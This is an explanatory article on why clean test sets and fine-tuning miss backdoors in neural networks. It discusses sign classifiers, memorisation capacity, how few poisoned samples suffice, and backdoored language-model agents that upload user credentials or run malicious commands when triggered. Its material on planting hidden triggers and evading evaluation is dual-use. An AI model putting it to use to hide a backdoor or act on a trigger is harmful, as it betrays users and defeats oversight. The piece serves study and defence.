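# Why clean test sets and fine-tuning miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the data

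## What are a backdoor, a clean test set and fine-tuning?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it behave in a particular way (the target behaviour) when its input contains a particular pattern (the trigger). On other inputs, a backdoored model works much as an honestly trained one would. For example, a backdoored classifier might sort photographs of road signs well into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, but read a stop sign as a speed limit when there is a yellow sticker on it. This example simplifies one that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built in *BadNets* (2017).

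Someone who receives such a classifier will usually measure its accuracy on photographs set aside for testing before relying on it, and perhaps train it further on their own photographs. If none of those photographs shows the sticker, these steps usually won't reveal the hidden rule, and the further training may leave it working.

### How a network computes and learns

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For the sign classifier the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a probability for each of the three classes; the class with the highest probability is the answer. In between are layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. A common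 choice for the fixed function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the activation is 0.8. If the first input drops to 0.1, the sum is −0.6 and the activation is zero, so the neuron contributes nothing to the next layer for that image. A real network has millions of weights or more. Training changes only the weights, a term that includes the biases from here on.

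Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A usual one for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class: about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

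new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 2 whose gradient entry is 0.5 becomes 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95. The training program repeats this update many thousands of times, each time on a new small batch of examples. The loss is a sum over the examples in the training data, so an image outside that data contributes nothing to it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It uses the same arithmetic as the original training, but it starts from weights that already work and usually uses fewer, more specialised data. The user may adjust all the weights, or replace the last few layers and train only those. For example, a user with a classifier for American signs might fine-tune it on Swedish ones, which avoids most of the computation needed to train a new model from scratch. Developers of language models do something similar on a larger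 scale when they turn a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text, into an assistant or agent. This stage is called post-training, and it combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs).

### Why anyone trusts a test score

A network can reach a low loss on its training images partly by memorising them, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new images. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They compute gradients on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the step size or to decide when to stop training, and keep the test set back until the end to estimate how the finished model will do on new images. People use these terms loosely, and Gu and colleagues write "validation set" for the images with which a user checks a finished model. "Held-out data" covers both validation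 and test sets.

The estimate assumes that the few thousand test photographs come from the same distribution as the millions that a car's camera will take, meaning that each kind of image makes up about the same share of both sets. Google's *Peril of Overfitting*, a page in an introductory course, lists the conditions under which a good test score indicates good performance on new data: the test set is large enough, the developer has not used it repeatedly, and the examples are drawn independently and at random from a single distribution.

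The last condition often fails even when no one intends harm. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, warns that models with excellent test accuracy can fail catastrophically when the data distribution changes. A sign classifier tested only on summer photographs may do badly in snow. A sticker also changes the inputs, but someone who knows the hidden rule decides when and where to place it.

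### Backdoors in numbers

Clean data are examples that contain no trigger and carry the correct label. A poisoned example is a training example that pairs the trigger with the target behaviour. In the simplest case, it is a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) explains that in a clean-label attack the training examples keep their original labels, so correct labels alone do not make a dataset clean.

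A trigger can also be a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the wrong suggestion. Its ordinary answers contain no clue to the phrase, and Khilar writes that to find it by testing "you would have to guess it".

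A trigger is normally something that rarely appears by accident. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists rarity in normal operation in its glossary as a condition for the attack to work, because a common trigger would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters until a model gets them wrong. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a model that no one has tampered with, whereas someone has to insert a backdoor.

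Three rates describe a backdoored model. The counts below are invented and assume a tester who knows about the sticker and can photograph signs with and without it.

| Images shown | Number | Correct answers | Stop signs answered "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, no sticker | 400 | 388 | 4 |
| Other signs, no sticker | 600 | 572 | not applicable |
| Stop signs with the sticker | 200 | 8 | 190 |

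Clean accuracy is the share of clean test examples that the model gets right, here (388 + 572) / 1,000, or 96%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, here 190 / 200, or 95%. The false triggering rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. In this example, the model can show that behaviour only on stop signs, so the rate covers only trigger-free stop signs and is 4 / 400, or 1%.

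A user who doesn't know about the sticker can fill in the first two rows and compute clean accuracy, but can't fill in the last row, which is needed to compute the attack success rate. The user can see the four misread stop signs, but they look like ordinary mistakes, and a classifier without a backdoor might make as many.

A tester who has the trigger should also run it on an honestly trained model, because that model will sometimes give the target label by mistake. Only the part of the suspect model's attack success rate above this baseline points to a backdoor. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a sentence about a trip to the cinema as a trigger in film reviews. Their backdoored model gave the target label to 96% of the reviews containing the sentence, while an honestly trained model gave that label to 6%. Gu and colleagues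 saw a larger effect with road signs, where adding a yellow square cut the average accuracy of their honestly trained classifier from 90% to 82%.

The false triggering rate depends heavily on which trigger-free inputs the tester tries. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the measure, defined it more narrowly, counting only inputs that contain part of the trigger. Two shortened forms of the cinema sentence set off the backdoor in more than 90% of reviews, and another did so in 40%. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tried 5,000 general-purpose queries on each of its backdoored language models and found false activations on between 0.1% and 1.2% of them. These figures are compatible because the film reviews were designed to come close to the trigger and the queries were not. For someone who doesn't know the trigger, near misses can therefore expose a backdoor that thousands of everyday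 inputs rarely activate.

### How a backdoor arrives, and who accepts it

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, lists three ways to insert a backdoor: poisoned data, malicious code in the training process, and direct changes to a model's weights. The person who ends up with the model can inspect different things in each case.

A user can end up with a backdoored model by training on data gathered by others, some of it poisoned. This user has the poisoned examples and could in principle find them. Another user may own a clean dataset but lack the computing power to train on it, and so hand the job to a dishonest outside firm. Searching the user's dataset then turns up nothing, because only the firm has the poisoned examples. A third user may download a checkpoint, a saved file of a model's weights, which somebody altered or trained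 with a backdoor before posting it. This user may have only the file and no training data to inspect. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) observes that in all three situations, a realistic defender does not know which trigger was used, or whether there is one.

What the user can do is test. Gu and colleagues write down the rule that most users follow in some form:

accept the model if its accuracy on held-out data ≥ a*

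The threshold a* may come from experience with the task, the accuracy of a simpler model the user trained in-house, or a contract with the trainer. In their account, the dishonest trainer never sees the user's held-out images. If a* is 95%, the sign classifier in the table passes. The user may also fine-tune the model first, as with the Swedish signs, and then apply the rule to the adapted model using held-out data from the new task.

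The rule catches many faults. If the classifier misread every stop sign, with or without a sticker, its clean accuracy would fall to 572 / 1,000, about 57%, and no one would accept it. Ordinary accuracy figures also usually reveal availability poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make a model worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this is because the damage is large. The rule is also easy to apply, since it requires a set of clean held-out examples, which Abad and colleagues describe as a standard assumption in the literature on defences.

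### Revealing a backdoor and removing it

Three claims about backdoors need different evidence: that a test fails to reveal a backdoor, that fine-tuning fails to reveal it, and that fine-tuning fails to remove it. Discussions of the subject often conflate them.

A test reveals a backdoor if its result would look different for a model with the backdoor than for one without it. A clean test produces an accuracy figure and perhaps a list of the misread images, so it misses the sticker rule when nothing in that figure or list stands out.

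Fine-tuning also produces measurements, though it isn't meant as a test. The user watches the loss fall during training and checks the accuracy at the end. If a hidden rule made the loss fall strangely or kept accuracy on the new task unusually low, these measurements would reveal the rule, even if fine-tuning didn't remove it.

Whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor depends on how the model would now respond to the trigger, so the natural measure is the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning. Suppose that fine-tuning on clean signs cuts this rate from 95% to 3% in one case, but only to 94% in another. Clean accuracy might rise from 96% to 97% in both cases, and a user without the trigger sticker could not tell them apart. That user may have removed a backdoor without learning that it existed, or may still be using a backdoored model in the belief that fine-tuning was a sufficient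 precaution. Researchers can report the difference because they planted the backdoor themselves and have its trigger.

Abad and colleagues list detection and removal as separate tasks, with removal coming after a defender has detected a backdoor. A user who fine-tunes as a precaution skips detection, and so has no known trigger to test the fine-tuned model with. The evidence on whether this precaution works is mixed. Vassilev and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a way to repair a model after someone has found a backdoor in it, but their taxonomy also cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted after users fine-tuned the models, and even after additional safety training.

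## How can one network hold a hidden rule and still score normally?

A backdoored sign classifier must sort ordinary signs correctly and misread stop signs that have the sticker. Gu and colleagues first describe a simple design in which one network classifies signs, another detects the sticker, and a final layer overrides the classifier when the sticker is present. A dishonest trainer usually can't deliver this design, because the user has specified the number and size of the layers. But ordinary training can fit both tasks into one network of the specified shape.

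### Why training arrives at two rules

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 photographs of stop signs with the label "stop". Someone has added copies of 50 of them, with the sticker and the label "speed limit". Each copy differs from its original only in the sticker and the label. A network that ignores the sticker has to treat a copy and its original alike. If it treats all the stop signs alike, the best it can do is to give "stop" a probability of 1,000/1,050, or about 0.952, and "speed limit" the remaining 0.048. Its total loss on these examples is

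1,000 × −ln(0.952) + 50 × −ln(0.048) ≈ 49 + 152 = 201

A network that uses the sticker can give the labelled class a probability of 0.99 in all 1,050 cases, for a total loss of about 11. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it favours weights that respond to the sticker. A large network could instead memorise the 50 copies individually, but they all share the sticker, so they tend to push the same weights in the same direction. Any change that makes the network answer "speed limit" without the sticker raises the loss on the 1,000 clean photographs.

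The clean examples matter as much as this arithmetic suggests. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to act as an agent that runs commands. In the poisoned conversations, the stated year was 2026 and the agent added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. When clean conversations were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor ran the extra command on at most 2% of trigger-free requests. When poisoned conversations were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The models above 2% had learned to upload credentials but had not tied this closely to the year, so a tester could catch them without knowing the trigger.

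The hidden rule can take up very little of the network. Suppose the sign classifier's last layer computes a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. An ordinary stop sign scores 6 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit". One neuron in the layer before responds to y, the amount of yellow on the sign on a scale from 0 to 1. Its activation is max(0, y − 0.5), and its weight in the "speed limit" score is 12. Without the sticker, y is close to 0, so the activation is zero and the scores stay at 6 and 1. With the sticker, y is 1, so the activation is 0.5. The "speed limit" score then rises to 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 7, and the classifier picks "speed limit".

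The hidden path is the set of weights and neurons through which the trigger produces the target behaviour. Here it is one neuron and its connections. This neuron is dormant, meaning its output is zero or close to zero on all the clean inputs tried, so it has no effect on clean accuracy. Because the neuron is dormant, clean fine-tuning may also barely change it.

### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether standard networks would learn two rules in this way. They started with a small handwritten-digit network that had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small grids of weights (filters) at every position in the image, and two fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every clean image.

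In one set of experiments, the trigger made the network classify one chosen digit as another. Across all 90 possible pairs, the backdoored network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. In another experiment, the trigger made the network answer with the next digit up, so that it classified a 3 as a 4. The average error on clean images was 0.50% without the backdoor and 0.48% with it, a difference of two images in 10,000. On triggered images, the backdoored network failed to give the next digit up only 0.56% of the time. The network still has to recognise a digit to add one to it, so the hidden rule relied on the network's normal digit recognition.

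The road-sign experiments used a larger network that finds signs in a photograph and sorts them into three classes. The dataset had 8,612 images, and the triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
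| Clean speed limits read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | not applicable | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The three backdoored networks had average accuracies of 87.1% to 90.2% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, and each misclassified more than 90% of stop signs carrying the trigger. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

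Accuracy on the speed-limit class fell by 3.6 to 12 points, more than average accuracy did. A user who required 85% accuracy in every class would have accepted the clean network and rejected all three backdoored ones, but still wouldn't have learned why those networks were weak on speed limits. With only one network per trigger, it is also hard to tell how much of the drop came from the backdoor rather than from chance differences between training runs.

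Gu and colleagues looked for the backdoor in a sign-recognition network whose trigger caused a random wrong answer. They compared the average activations of its last convolutional layer on clean and triggered signs. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not change the activations of the other neurons. In the digit networks, they found filters for the trigger in the first layer. They found none there in the sign networks, perhaps because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so a network needs several layers to detect the trigger.

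### Retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues then simulated a user who downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which their dataset sorts into five classes. They froze the convolutional layers, so training didn't change those layers' weights, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. For comparison, they adapted an American network without a backdoor in the same way.

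The backdoored network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and the honest one 72.7%, so a user choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. On signs with the trigger, the backdoored network scored 61.6% and the honest one 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest one's by 2.5. This effect is much weaker than the original backdoor's, since the backdoored network still classified most triggered signs correctly.

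The neurons that had responded to the American trigger were in the last convolutional layer. That layer was frozen, so retraining could not have removed them, and they responded in the Swedish network too. The test therefore shows only that new final layers, trained from scratch on clean images, did not learn to ignore those neurons. Updating all the weights might have produced a different result.

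The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an average drop of 25% in accuracy, for a version whose backdoor the researchers had strengthened by editing weights directly. That version scored 45.1% on triggered signs. Its accuracy on clean signs was 68.3%, below the honestly trained network's 72.7%, and a clean test could show that loss.

### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) show when a model for a two-class problem can learn a hidden rule without losing accuracy on clean data. They describe a backdoor as "learning two classifiers in one" and ask whether the available models have enough capacity for the second.

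Suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and "no" otherwise. The correct answer depends only on whether x₁ is positive. In clean data x₂ is always 0, so w₂ has no effect. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) therefore give the same answer to every clean input, and no clean test of any size can distinguish the two models. The trigger sets x₂ to 1. For x₁ = −0.7, the first model computes −0.7 and correctly answers "no", while the second computes −0.7 + 5 = 4.3 and answers "yes". Because x₁ always lies between −1 and 1, the second model answers "yes" to every triggered input. The dark corner of the digit images corresponds to x₂.

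A clean test would reveal the hidden rule if clean inputs also varied in x₂. Suppose x₂ can take any value between −1 and 1 in clean data. The model with weights (1, 5) now gets many clean inputs wrong. For example, when x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, it computes 1.0 and incorrectly answers "yes".

Manoj and Blum measure this with a quantity called memorisation capacity, which depends on the true rule, the distribution of clean inputs and the set of models that training can choose from. It is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs such that, for every assignment of "yes" or "no" to each group, some available model gives those answers and still agrees with the true rule on clean inputs with probability 1. For a backdoor, the relevant group consists of the triggered versions of all inputs from one class.

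They prove that if the capacity for such groups is at least 1, a backdoor exists that succeeds once there are enough poisoned examples, however many clean examples the learner adds. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor can meet their conditions for success. For models like the one above, if the input has d numbers and the clean data vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s. The capacity is zero if the clean data fill a convex region that extends in all d directions, with no gaps.

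More flexible models can have spare capacity even without empty directions. Suppose the input is a single number anywhere between 0 and 1, the true answer switches once along that range, and the model can switch up to five times. An isolated exception uses two switches, one into the wrong answer and one back out, so the four spare switches allow two exceptions. If each exception is a single point, a random clean input has zero probability of landing on either.

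These proofs assume a learner that finds the model with the lowest training error, and they require perfect behaviour on clean inputs. Manoj and Blum also describe a case in which the training loss would warn the person training the model. If the trigger changes the input by no more than the gap between the two classes, and the training method limits the size of the weights, no allowed model can fit a large enough set of clean and poisoned examples, so the loss stays above zero. A user who receives only the finished model would not see this warning.

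Nobody can calculate the memorisation capacity of a large neural network, but other measurements give a sense of scale. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random data, which contain no patterns to generalise from, and estimated that the models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, can hold about 675 megabytes, and a rule linking one phrase to one behaviour would need a tiny part of that. Normal training also uses this capacity. In separate experiments on increasingly large datasets that did contain patterns, the models memorised their training data until the capacity was full and then began to generalise.

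A model can also be accurate on clean data without being flexible enough to learn a backdoor easily. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) varied model complexity through training settings and found a range of settings in which models were highly accurate on clean data and also resisted backdoors.

### When the hidden rule has a price

Some backdoors work but lower accuracy on clean inputs. In the digit experiments by Gu and colleagues, a larger share of poisoned images lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives a similar effect for a linear model, where increasing the poisoned share at a fixed trigger strength weakens the model's fit to the features that separate the true classes. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives limits on the error for clean and triggered inputs that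 depend on the size and direction of the trigger and the distribution of the clean data, as well as on the poisoned share.

When the poisoned share is small, there is a mathematical reason to expect a very small cost. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, consider corrupted data without a trigger. If ε is the corrupted share and the loss is smooth, the trained weights move away from the clean optimum by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is at its minimum there, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small movement raises it only by the square of the distance:

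rise in clean loss ≈ constant × ε²

Reducing the corrupted share, ε, from 1% to 0.1% would therefore make the drop in normal performance a hundred times smaller. The paper's own training runs did not follow this formula exactly. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, rose with a power of ε that was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training. A trigger should make the drop smaller still, because the model can confine the bad behaviour to inputs that contain the trigger.

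### How few poisoned examples are enough?

If the drop in normal performance depends on the share of poisoned data, an attacker who needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples benefits from large datasets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number is enough. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

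The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text on 300 test prompts, and counted a rise above 50 as a noticeable breakdown. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. 100 documents were not enough to implant the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

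Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also published the results by number of poisoned documents seen. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the text generated after the trigger began to break down after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, even though the larger model had been trained on almost twice as much clean text by then.

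Theory had also suggested this result, since the number of poisoned examples in the theorem by Manoj and Blum does not depend on the number of clean ones. In the theorem, the number of poisoned examples grows with the flexibility of the models, but the experiments showed no such growth over a twentyfold range of model sizes. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples.

Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. On eight standard benchmarks, a backdoored version scored within one percentage point of the original. The backdoor was easier to detect with phrases that resembled the trigger, because they sometimes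 caused the switch too, but further clean training largely corrected this. In fine-tuning experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

Later fine-tuning experiments also found that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough, though the number varied widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), models answered triggered prompts with "Sure" nearly every time after training on 20 to 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Clean accuracy stayed almost constant throughout.

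The agent studied by Pallakonda and colleagues needed far more poisoned conversations. In 161 training runs, no backdoor reached a 90% attack success rate with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned conversations still predicted success better than their share of the training data did. Near the threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs with the same data had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final training losses were almost identical, so nobody could have told from the loss alone which runs had learned the backdoor.

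A complicated trigger can also increase the number of examples needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) varied a measure of trigger complexity, k, where k = 1 is a single token. At k = 10, most runs missed the target error rate even with 10,000 examples.

One result fits less well with the idea that a backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) trained models of DNA sequences on a gradually rising share of poisoned data. No trigger had a detectable effect until about 0.35% of the data seen so far was poisoned, and the effect levelled off by 1% across different model and dataset sizes. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the effect should have levelled off at a smaller share in larger datasets. It may have done so in some, since 1% is only an upper limit on where the levelling off occurred.

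*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest limit on the figure of 250 poisoned documents. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, turned the models into command-line agents with clean post-training, and tested whether a trigger made them run a malicious command. They gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt contained the command. The success rate was 0% at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at most 1.4% with 2,500.

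Even 50,000 documents gave erratic results for a rare-string trigger of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, with one run each. The gibberish experiments used a simpler behaviour and measured it before any post-training, so these figures don't contradict them. With poisoned text at 0.1% of the pretraining data, a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths had a 92.7% success rate in the largest agent. At that share, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, across the triggers and types of poisoned document they tried, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

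## Why does a clean test set say nothing about a trigger it does not contain?

A test score is an average over the inputs that a tester happened to draw. Write D for the distribution that the test items come from, f for the model, and ℓ for the loss on one item, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss on a random item from D:

R(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from D

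With this loss, the risk is the error rate, which the score on a test set estimates. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good held-out score as a kind of contract about a model's average performance, which covers only future data from the same distribution.

Suppose a clean sign classifier and a backdoored one give the same answer to every photograph that D can produce, and differ only on stop signs with the yellow sticker, which D never produces. Each test photograph then adds the same loss to both, so the two classifiers have the same risk and the same score on test sets of any size drawn from D. Any other measure computed from their answers to those photographs will also be equal. Real backdoored models do differ slightly from clean ones on clean inputs, as the road-sign networks of Gu and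 colleagues did, but models trained without a backdoor also differ from one another.

### When the trigger is rare but not absent

People do sometimes stick yellow notes on road signs, so a large test set might contain the trigger by accident. If p is the share of triggered inputs in D, then

risk = (1 − p) × clean risk + p × triggered risk

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines risk in use this way and gives the trigger different frequencies in the test data and in use. The table describes a classifier that misclassifies 5% of clean images and 95% of triggered images and is tested on 10,000 random images.

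| Trigger frequency p | Chance of at least one triggered image | Expected number | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 5.00009% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 5.0009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 5.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10 | 5.09% |

At one in a million, the test will probably miss the trigger altogether. If it does include one triggered image and the classifier gets it wrong, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. The score varies by much more than that from one random test set to the next. Its standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is

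√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.22 points. Even at one in 1,000, where the test set contains about ten triggered images, the backdoor adds only about nine mistakes to the 500 that the tester expects anyway. That is 0.09 points, less than half the standard error. To notice the backdoor, someone would have to look through the mistakes one by one and see that several of them share a sticker.

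Srivastava also calculates how many random inputs a tester needs to encounter the trigger. If each input contains the trigger with probability p, the first triggered input arrives after 1/p inputs on average. A 95% chance of at least one takes about ln(20)/p inputs, which is 2,996 when p is one in 1,000 and about 3 million when p is one in a million.

In use, an attacker decides how often the trigger appears. On a road where every stop sign has a sticker, p is 1 for stop signs, and the classifier's error rate there is 95%. An honest classifier that ignores stickers would still have an error rate of 5%. If both produced the same test results, any method of predicting the error rate from those results must make the same prediction for both, so it will be at least 45 points off for one of them. Srivastava proves a more general version that allows for the chance of meeting the trigger during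 the test. Let m be the number of test items, ε the trigger's frequency in the test data, δ its minimum frequency in use, and L the difference between triggered and clean risk. For whichever of the two models it predicts less well, any method then has an expected error of at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

With δ = 1, L = 0.9, ε = one in a million and m = 10,000, this is about 0.22, or 22 points. The figure is lower than 45 because the proof uses a conservative constant. The theorem assumes that the two models behave identically whenever the trigger is absent.

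### What a run without failures proves

Some failures are easy to recognise. If an agent uploads a user's credentials, a tester who reads its commands can see that something is wrong without knowing the trigger. Suppose the tester runs n requests and sees no upload. If uploads happened at a rate r, the probability of seeing none would be

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 requests without an upload, the upper limit is 0.03%.

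The calculation assumes that the requests are independent draws from one distribution, and its result applies only to that distribution. Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent to upload credentials when triggered by the year 2026. If someone had tested such an agent in 2025 with 3,000 genuine requests, all stating the current year, and seen no uploads, the rule of three would have put the upload rate below 0.1%. That would have been correct for requests made in 2025. But from 1 January 2026, every request would have stated the trigger year, and the agent could have uploaded credentials almost every time.

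A low limit on the failure rate doesn't mean that the failure can't happen. A backdoor that fires on one request in a million is well within a limit of 3 in 10,000, even if it works every time the trigger is present.

### More data from the same source

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the same average. If D contains no triggered inputs, a million photographs from D contain none. If the trigger appears once in a million, a larger test set will include more triggered images, but their share stays the same. In the example with error rates of 5% and 95%, the trigger raises the overall error rate by 0.00009 percentage points. The tester would need nearly 60 billion labelled photographs to shrink the standard error to that size, and would also have to know the error rate without the backdoor.

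In cross-validation, the developer divides a dataset into, say, five parts, trains five models on four parts each, and tests each model on the part left out of its training. This gives a steadier estimate when data are scarce, but a trigger missing from the dataset is missing from every part. Cross-validation also evaluates a training procedure by running it several times, so it can't assess a downloaded checkpoint.

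*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) shows that the problem goes beyond backdoors. Its method trains several models that score about equally on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. The paper concludes that, without further assumptions, validation on familiar data does not reliably identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data.

### A validation set that rewards the backdoor

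A user who trains on data gathered by others may split off part of it for validation. If some of the data is poisoned, the validation set will contain the trigger, but with the wrong labels.

The 1,000 photographs of stop signs from the earlier example and the 50 copies with the sticker and the label "speed limit" make a dataset of 1,050 images. A validation set drawn from a random fifth of them contains, on average, 200 clean photographs and 10 poisoned ones. A classifier that ignores the sticker and reads all 210 signs as stop signs is marked wrong on the poisoned ones and scores 200/210, or 95.2%. A backdoored classifier that reads signs with the sticker as speed limit signs and the rest as stop signs scores 210/210, even though it is the worse classifier.

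If q is the poisoned share of the validation set, then

validation error = (1 − q) × clean error + q × (1 − attack success rate)

A more effective backdoor therefore lowers the validation error. A user who keeps the training checkpoint with the lowest validation error will, other things being equal, keep the one in which the backdoor works best. When q is as small as in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the effect on the score is too small to influence that choice, but the backdoor still isn't counted as an error.

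Anyone who looked at the ten poisoned photographs would see stop signs labeled "speed limit". If those labels were corrected, the backdoored classifier's accuracy would drop to 95.2%, and all its mistakes would be on signs with stickers. Correcting labels doesn't help against a clean-label attack, because the triggered training images usually belong to the target class already, so the backdoor's answer for them is also correct.

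### Guessing the trigger

Instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up, a tester could search for it. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

The vocabularies in Khilar's experiments ranged from 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. At 1,000 queries a second, trying every three-token string would take about 4,000 years with the smallest vocabulary and about 110,000 years with the largest. Khilar's trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in the smallest vocabulary, and trying every four-token string there would take about 185 million years.

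These figures hold only if one query is enough to test each string, and it may not be. Khilar's trigger only makes the model agree with a suggested answer, so a tester who typed the trigger before a question with no suggested answer would probably see nothing unusual.

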